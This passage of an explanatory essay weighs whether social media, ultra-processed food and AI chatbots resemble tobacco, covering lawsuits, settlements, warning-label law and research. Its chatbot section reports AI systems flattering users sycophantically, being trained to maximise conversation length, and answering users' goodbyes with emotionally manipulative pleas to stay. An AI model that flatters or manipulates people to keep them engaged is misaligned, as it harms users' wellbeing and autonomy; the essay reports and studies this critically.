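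Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, explain that the states will receive about $5.3 billion of this only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay the same amount.

A company may settle even if it expects to win, so a settlement this large is not necessarily an admission of wrongdoing. Meta had told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible. But on Meta's figure, even a 2% chance of losing that much would mean an expected cost of $28 billion, more than the roughly $18 billion it agreed to pay the states and Texas. Spread over ten years, $18 billion is also less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. The states also had reason to settle, since they could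 have lost at trial or on appeal.

The trial stopped before the jury decided whether Meta had deceived the public or designed its apps to encourage compulsive use. The settlement doesn't decide those questions for later cases. Individuals and school districts can still sue, and the agreement states that it sets no legal standard of care outside the places that joined it.

### The second Los Angeles trial

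The next bellwether trial in Los Angeles would have tested the claims of two teenagers, S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18. They said they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at about 9, and blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

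The plaintiffs' lawyers announced a settlement with Snap on 2 November. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the terms were not public. Without knowing the sum, it is hard to judge how strong the case was, because Snap may have paid a large amount to settle a strong claim or a small amount to avoid the cost of a trial.

Two other young people whose cases were next in line for trial had already settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies. K.G.M.'s case was so far the only young user's lawsuit to have produced a verdict. Bellwether trials are meant to help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth, but one verdict is a poor guide to thousands of cases. The cases that reach a jury may also be atypical, because companies have more reason to settle,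 and plaintiffs to drop, the cases they expect to lose.

### The European cases

European regulators do not have to prove that a company meant to make users lose control. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures to reduce them, and a company can break that rule through carelessness.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive features could harm users. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools and that parents needed time and skill to set up parental controls. TikTok rejected the findings.

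The Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission criticised infinite scroll and autoplay and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to mental health, including children's. In the American lawsuits, Meta has denied designing its platforms to addict young people. The Commission can find a breach without showing that Meta meant to addict anyone, so that denial doesn't fully address its findings.

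Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can respond, and do not determine the outcome. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta at its 2025 revenue. TikTok may find it particularly hard to argue that it had no reason to examine compulsive use, since its own staff called such use "rampant" in 2021.

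## Testing the comparison with tobacco and sugar

The Meta employee who worried about looking like a tobacco company was writing to colleagues, but politicians now make the comparison in public. Senator Ed Markey said in March 2026 that Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment had arrived, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. He meant social media. Stan extends the idea to AI, citing Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product. The comparison combines seven claims:

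1. The product causes physical dependence, so that people feel ill without it.
2. A large share of users become dependent.
3. Using more of it does more harm.
4. Its makers adjust it to increase consumption.
5. They know about the harm and conceal it.
6. They target the young.
7. It harms people who do not use it.

A company can behave like a cigarette maker while selling something much less dangerous, so evidence for claims 4 to 6 does not establish the other four.

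### How cigarettes cause dependence

*From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026) describes cigarettes as engineered delivery systems. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds and triggers a release of dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn which actions to repeat. The pleasure soon fades. As the body clears the nicotine, the smoker may become irritable and tired, and another cigarette brings relief. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes and takes ten puffs from each inhales 200 small doses of nicotine a day.

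Cigarette manufacturers keep nicotine at about 1% to 2% of the tobacco's weight, because smokers get little effect from less and feel sick from more. They also add ammonia, which is thought to help the lungs absorb nicotine. The speed of delivery matters as much as the amount. Gearhardt and colleagues note that a nicotine patch often contains more nicotine than a cigarette but is rarely addictive, because it releases the drug slowly and without the taste and ritual of smoking.

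*Probability and Predictors of Transition from First Use to Dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) estimated from a large US survey that 68% of nicotine users become dependent at some point, compared with 23% of alcohol users and 21% of cocaine users.

### How researchers showed that smoking causes cancer

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, 1950) compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then began following British doctors. Over 50 years, male doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 25 times the rate of those who had never smoked, and those who smoked fewer than 15 died of it at about eight times that of those who had never smoked.

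The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959) that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking itself had no effect, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. Tar also caused tumours in mice, and people who quit smoking lowered their risk. In 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

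Cornfield's reasoning shows why the evidence on social media is weaker. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, children whose addictive use of social media rose had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour. A third factor only 2.14 times as common among those children could explain this if it affected suicidal behaviour strongly enough. Trouble at home could plausibly be that much more common.

Researchers can randomly assign people to use less social media, whereas they could never have assigned people to take up smoking. In the trial that paid people to cut down on social media, well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations. But the trial lasted only weeks, so it would have missed any harm that takes decades to develop, as lung cancer does.

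### What tobacco companies hid, and the 1998 settlement

In 1963 a lawyer for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The school districts suing Meta have found embarrassing chats and unpublished research, but they have not found a private admission that contradicts a public denial as directly.

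During the 1990s almost every US state sued the tobacco industry, mainly to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately. The other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. They also agreed to stop using cartoons in advertisements, putting up billboards, selling branded merchandise and targeting people under 18. They had to publish internal documents from the lawsuits and close industry bodies that had spread doubt about the science.

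The annual payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell. The companies raised prices to cover the cost, so the agreement worked partly like a tax. The agreement included no ruling on whether the companies had broken the law, but in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had deceived the public about smoking for decades and had marketed to teenagers.

Meta's settlement with the states limits the product as well as costing money, but it may leave less of a public record. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, warns that the public will now see only part of the evidence emerging at the Oakland trial.

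### Is sugar addictive?

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products, such as soft drinks, sweets and many packaged snacks, made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Gearhardt and colleagues argue that the worst of them work like cigarettes. They note that the tobacco companies R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris bought food makers including Nabisco, Kraft and General Foods. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *How Big Tobacco Helped Build the Ultra-Processed Products Industry* (2026) describes further research on these links, published in the American Journal of Public Health.

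Their biological argument begins with dopamine. In animal experiments, sugar raises dopamine about 150% above its normal level, which is within the range for nicotine. Refined carbohydrates and fat together can raise it further, and foods such as ice cream and crisps combine the two in proportions rarely found in nature. Processing also removes fibre and water that would slow digestion. Manufacturers may also choose flavours that fade quickly. A flavour designer said in a television interview that a taste should not linger, because people won't eat more if it does.

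The dopamine comparison is weaker than it sounds. Dopamine also rises with activities that nobody calls addictive. Darcey and colleagues (2025) found no significant average rise in dopamine in scans of 50 adults who had drunk a milkshake rich in sugar and fat. Gearhardt and colleagues say their article is a conceptual analysis rather than a systematic review, so they did not try to collect and weigh every study for and against.

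Much of the evidence for sugar addiction comes from rats. Avena, Rada and Hoebel (2008), in *Evidence for Sugar Addiction*, describe rats that went without food for 12 hours a day and then had access to sugar water. The rats began to binge, and showed signs of withdrawal when they lost access. Westwater, Fletcher and Ziauddeen (2016), in *Sugar Addiction*, object that rats behave this way only when researchers restrict their access, and find little evidence of sugar addiction in humans. Supporters can reply that people who eat compulsively usually crave chocolate or pizza, not plain sugar.

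About 14% of adults meet questionnaire criteria for addiction to ultra-processed food, according to a 2023 BMJ analysis led by Gearhardt. That figure has the same weakness as the survey figures for social media addiction, because it isn't based on diagnoses.

There is better evidence that processing makes people eat more. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues gave 20 adults an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed one for another two, in random order. Participants could eat as much as they liked, and they ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. Like the autoplay trial, this study shows that a product's design can increase consumption, but not that anyone was addicted. Gearhardt and colleagues themselves say the harms of ultra-processed foods are clear whether or not the foods are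 addictive.

The sugar industry also paid for research. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reports that an industry group paid Harvard scientists for a 1967 review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and blamed fat. The review did not disclose the payment. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer reply that undisclosed funding was normal then and that the scientists already held these views.

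A year later, Kearns and colleagues described a case that more closely resembles Project Mercury. The same industry group had funded a study of rats whose early results suggested a possible link between sugar and bladder cancer, then stopped paying for it, and the results were never published. The industry's current trade association says the study was late and over budget. As with Meta's explanation, this may be true, but the public still did not learn of the results the sponsor had seen.

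### Social media and chatbots on the same seven claims

An hour on social media is not a standard dose, because a teenager might spend it messaging a friend or watching videos about self-harm. In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, cited a study in which adolescents who used social media for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of anxiety and depression symptoms. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between total screen time at about age 10 and later suicidal behaviour. Neither study randomly assigned participants' hours of use.

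| Claim | Tobacco | Sugar or ultra-processed food | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical dependence | Yes; Gearhardt and colleagues describe withdrawal | Disputed; Avena and colleagues saw withdrawal in rats | Wadsley and Ihssen found no rise in craving | Not known |
| Share who become dependent | 68% of users, by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' estimate | 14% of adults on questionnaires, in the BMJ analysis | 11% of adolescents had "problematic" use in the HBSC survey | Not known |
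| Harm rises with dose | Yes, in Doll and Hill's study of doctors | Gearhardt and colleagues cite links between high intake and disease | Mixed; Murthy and Xiao's team point different ways | Not known |
| Adjusted to increase consumption | Yes; Gearhardt and colleagues describe additives | Yes; a flavour designer said so on television | Yes; Meta credited better recommendations with longer use | Meta reported more engagement from personalised replies |
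| Knowledge and concealment | Yes, Judge Kessler found | Kearns and colleagues found undisclosed funding | Meta left Project Mercury unpublished; intent to conceal is disputed | Not known |
| Targeting of the young | Yes, Judge Kessler found | Gearhardt and colleagues describe bright colours in foods for young people | Meta made teenagers its top priority | Not known |
| Harm to non-users | Yes; the Surgeon General linked second-hand smoke to cancer in 1986 | Gearhardt and colleagues cite health care costs | Students who quit alone feel left out, in Bursztyn and colleagues' study | Florida alleges a role in mass shootings, Stan reports |

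Social media resembles tobacco most closely in how companies have developed and marketed it. The medical resemblance is much weaker. The two also harm non-users differently, since second-hand smoke damages people's lungs, while a student without TikTok mainly misses out on contact with friends. Extending the comparison to chatbots is still mostly guesswork.

### Objections to the comparison

Both main diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder, so the common objection that social media involves no drug does not rule out addiction. Gambling may also be a better comparison than nicotine in other ways. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2% of adults have gambling disorder, far below the share of nicotine users who become dependent, yet some people with the disorder lose their homes. Separate evidence is still needed to show whether scrolling is addictive, and for how many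 people.

Social media also has benefits that cigarettes lack. People use it to keep in touch with relatives, find work, and meet others with the same illness or hobby. A policy that aimed to end its use, as many health campaigners aim to do with smoking, would sacrifice these benefits. Food is a better comparison in this respect, because people have to eat and regulators can try to change the product. In *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) reply to a critic that governments can promote good diets and act against addictive engineering at the same time.

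Another objection is that the average harm is small. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would typically be 0.06 standard deviations below average in well-being.

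A small average effect can hide a badly affected minority. If 50 pupils in a school of 1,000 each lost a full standard deviation (SD) of well-being and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.05 SD, the same as if every pupil had lost 0.05 SD. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by following the same pupils and measuring how each responds to changes in use. Anyone who argues that a small average hides serious harm to a minority still has to identify the pupils who are badly affected.

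### Warning labels and free speech

In June 2024 Murthy asked Congress to require a Surgeon General's warning on social media, citing evidence that tobacco warnings raise awareness and change behaviour. Congress has not done so, but Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York have passed their own warning-label laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *State-Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front*. Zack Stephenson, a Minnesota legislator who supported the state's law, likened big tech to big tobacco (MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026)).

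New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers platforms with addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll. Users will see a message they cannot skip for 10 seconds when they first open an app each day, and for 30 seconds after three hours of use (Pauze, 2026, *New York Wants To Force Social Media Apps To Display Mental Health*). The message will say that social media may benefit some young users but that "excessive use may be associated with significant mental health harms". Adults will see it too unless the platform has reasonably determined that they are over 17 (*Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law*, 2026).

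NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, has challenged all four laws. Colorado's would have warned users under 18 after an hour on a platform, but a federal judge blocked it in November 2025, before it took effect. Minnesota's was on hold when it was due to start on 1 July 2026 (Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). California's is due to start in January 2027, and NetChoice has asked a federal court to strike it down.

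The cases depend on how American law treats speech that the government requires. A state can make a business add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information to advertisements and other commercial speech. If the speech is not commercial, the state must show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado applied this stricter test and found that Colorado would probably fail it. He noted that the state could inform minors itself and had already set up a resource bank to do so, The Denver Gazette reports.

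Colorado has appealed, arguing that its warnings are "factual, research-based information" (MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026)). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and others say the message is neither factual nor uncontroversial (MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026)). New York's wording is easier to defend as fact, because "may be associated" describes only a correlation, but many readers will take it to mean that social media causes the harm. The first US cigarette packet warning, in 1966, also used cautious wording ("may be hazardous"), but by then the Surgeon General's committee had established that smoking causes disease.

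A New York label might reduce use even if nobody reads it. In the Danish trial, a brief wait before an app opened reduced teenagers' use by 38%. This result supports the state's case that the label would work, but it also supports NetChoice's complaint that the warning obstructs access to speech instead of merely informing people.

### Taxes, age limits and changes to the product

Cigarette taxes reduce smoking because smokers pay more for every packet. Social media users usually pay nothing, so a tax would have to change what the company does. A flat tax on profits would take a share of what autoplay earns, but keeping autoplay would still be more profitable than removing it. Charging the company for each minute a user spends beyond two hours a day could change that, though it would treat a long talk with a friend the same as a long run of clips. Such a charge is hard to justify without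 better evidence that harm rises with time spent.

The claims about targeting and the vulnerability of the young support age limits, even without proof that most users become dependent. Age limits restrict access to speech more than a label does, but American courts do not always reject them. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick criticises the decision in *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis) for relying on "cherry-picked" horror stories.

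The comparison with food mainly supports changing the product. In 2016 Britain announced a levy on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and many manufacturers cut the sugar to avoid it. The share of drinks above that threshold fell from about half in 2015 to 15% in early 2019. California will try something similar in January by banning addictive features for children, unless Meta, TikTok and Google persuade a court to stop it (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Legislators can name autoplay or infinite scroll in a law, but they have no measure for a personalised feed comparable to grams of sugar in a drink.

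Tobacco also shows how a redesign can fail. Companies sold "light" cigarettes as safer, but smokers took deeper or more frequent puffs and got little or no benefit. A screen-time limit that a teenager can dismiss with one tap may also do little, so a regulator should check whether compulsive use falls, not just whether the company has added the limit.

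## Applying the same tests to chatbots and AI companions

A chatbot conversation stops after every reply unless the user writes again, so it has the stopping cues that an endless feed lacks. Features that prolong use must therefore make people want to send another message, or bring them back later. This applies to both general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, for example, gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters created by its users.

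### Features that can prolong a conversation

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A woman told that her business plan is brilliant may want to discuss it longer than if she were told it would lose money. Memory lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations, so she doesn't have to explain herself again and has a reason not to switch to a rival. A human-like persona, with a name, jokes and apparent feelings, can make the exchange feel like a friendship.

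Many chatbots end a reply with a question or an offer, such as to turn the answer into a table, which the user can accept with one word. Some companion apps also message users first, which works like a push notification, or appeal to them to stay when they say goodbye.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that tested persona and memory. In the trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the language model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which they defined as joking, claiming to have emotions and showing interest in the user. They also gave some chatbots access to past conversations.

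Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the largest effect, and people liked the most effusive version less. Memory made little difference to attachment, although users clearly noticed it.

### How users' ratings can produce flattery

Training can lead a language model to flatter users even if nobody asks for it. Once the model has learned to predict text, its makers have it answer prompts. Software scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

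Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer would earn 8 points for quality and a thumbs-up from half of users, while a flattering answer would earn 6 points and a thumbs-up from 80%. If each thumbs-up adds 5 points, the frank answer has the higher average score, 10.5 to 10. If each adds 10 points, the flattering answer scores higher, 14 to 13. Over many thousands of prompts, the second scoring rule would push the model towards flattery, although its designers had only decided to give more weight to users' opinions.

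OpenAI believes that something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. An update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It initially concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

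Before launch, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A plaintiff could reasonably argue that OpenAI should have tested for a risk it knew about. There is no sign in the company's account that anyone wanted the model to flatter people, though OpenAI chose what to include. OpenAI also doesn't say in the account whether the flattery made people use ChatGPT longer.

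Ratings of single conversations can also mislead a company about what its regular users will value. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

### Training for longer conversations

Some companies have trained chatbots to keep people talking. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company trained a second program on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one predicted most likely to keep the user writing. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased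 user retention, the share of people who kept coming back, by more than 30%.

Chai's app also lets people ask for a new version of a reply, which is a little like pulling a slot machine's lever again. The company treated these requests as a sign that the first reply had failed, so its training could discourage such requests.

Meta has used similar methods on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main training signal came from trained reviewers, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also selected examples for further training using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

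After the public launch, Meta ran week-long A/B tests of eight new versions, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did. The other version did not increase engagement, although it scored very well with the program that predicted reviewers' preferences. Letting people request pictures made them use the characters 1.7% more regularly.

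This is unusually direct evidence that a company designed a chatbot to increase use. Some of the increase may have come because later versions followed users' instructions more reliably and refused fewer harmless requests, which made the product better.

### What companies earn from longer conversations

Suppose each reply costs a company half a cent in computing power. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and receives 300 replies leaves the company $18.50, while one who receives 3,000 leaves it $5. If the app is free and earns one cent from ads for each reply, the user who receives 300 replies leaves the company $1.50 after costs, and the one who receives 3,000 leaves it $15.

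Companion apps often have several sources of income. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six and found that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and that all except Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium extras. Companion apps also tend to lose many users over time, which gives their makers a reason to encourage attachment as well as long sessions.

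Prolonging conversations and getting users to return can be conflicting aims. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, found that people who had very long conversations came back less often. This is only a correlation, but a company that depends on subscription renewals may have reason to prefer short, useful conversations.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. However, its account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among what it examines when testing a new model. A court would want to know whether OpenAI would release a version that people liked but used less.

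### Appeals to stay when the user says goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of the six apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

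The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when told to. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of the manipulative messages, chosen at random. The person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average further messages in the experiment |
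|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Implying that leaving causes hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
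| Pretending to hold the user back | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |

People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the chatbot hinted at something they would miss, compared with 16 after an ordinary farewell. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

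That comes close to showing unwanted use, although the use lasted only a minute or so. The participants had also been told to say goodbye, so they may have been less determined to go than people who needed to leave. In a separate experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that used them could lose customers.

The audit cannot show who was responsible for the replies. A company may have instructed its chatbot to plead, or the model may have learned to do so from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. The most common tactic was also one of the least effective, which would be odd if the companies had chosen their tactics by testing them.

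A fixed message is better evidence of a company's choices, because somebody at the company presumably wrote or approved it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

### Emotional reliance

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two related studies of emotional reliance in March and April 2025. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

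People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned text. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text users. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, so adjusting for time loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

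The study's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

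The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. As with social media, an average could therefore hide a badly affected minority.

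Kirk and colleagues have better evidence about causes because they randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers consider a sign of developing dependency.

However, relationship-seeking chatbots produced only about one more such person for every 23 users than colder ones did, so most of the 23% would probably have shown the same pattern with a colder chatbot. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The warmer chatbots neither improved nor worsened loneliness and mental health over the month.

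Researchers can also study reliance by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Among those who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations.

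The results give little sign of withdrawal, since two weeks without AI did not clearly affect people's mood. They also don't clearly show habit formation. People in the two-week group later said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The increase in loneliness from using AI, if it holds up, may therefore have little to do with compulsion. It may instead arise because people have fewer reasons to contact each other, as when someone asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap instead of phoning her brother. However, the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest.

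### Evidence of compulsive use

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, points out that chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis. Survey estimates vary as widely as they do for social media. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. The second survey included about a quarter fewer pupils, so part of the rise may reflect who took part. The paper also cites a study that found addictive patterns in 33% of 248 students in Zimbabwe.

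Time spent is a poor guide to problematic AI use too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that time-based measures did not fit well with how young adults described their own dependence on chatbots. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, later reported more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did.

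This is only thin evidence that a child who confides in a chatbot needs more attention than one who uses it constantly for homework, though it may be sensible for a parent to assume so. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so either could have led to the other. The problematic-use scale they adapted also counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety as a symptom, which makes some overlap with emotional use almost automatic. They left out the scale's question about failed attempts to cut down, the symptom that matters most for compulsive use, because another questionnaire in the survey overlapped with it.

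Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described addictive chatbot use. Some said they had neglected other parts of their lives or relapsed after trying to quit. The researchers identified three patterns: escaping into role-play, becoming attached to a companion, and asking one question after another to gain knowledge. The last pattern suggests that general assistants can also become hard to stop using.

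The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so their study cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that some users believe they cannot stop, which is a good reason to follow these users over time and check what they have lost.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots*, expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model.

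Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Most of their examples involve violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice or delusions. Other claims concern children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

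Only part of these lawsuits is about engagement. The eight states argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. That claim needs different evidence from the claims about self-harm. A chatbot could encourage a suicidal teenager in a single conversation, so his family would not have to show that he used it compulsively. Someone may also stay up every night talking to an AI companion without ever receiving dangerous advice.

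The GPT-4o update will probably feature in the engagement claims. It shows that OpenAI's training produced sycophancy and that the company released the update despite some doubts. But OpenAI withdrew it within days. To prove that the company intended to build dependency, the states would need evidence that managers valued flattery because it kept people talking.

Character.AI has faced claims of both kinds. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from several families, including one from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that the product encouraged dependency and that its messages contributed to his death. The parties did not publish the terms, and no jury decided either claim.

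OpenAI has denied responsibility in an earlier lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. This defence addresses a claim about self-harm but not one about engagement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the training to steer the model away from sycophancy, and it later said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

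### Where the case is weaker or stronger than for social media

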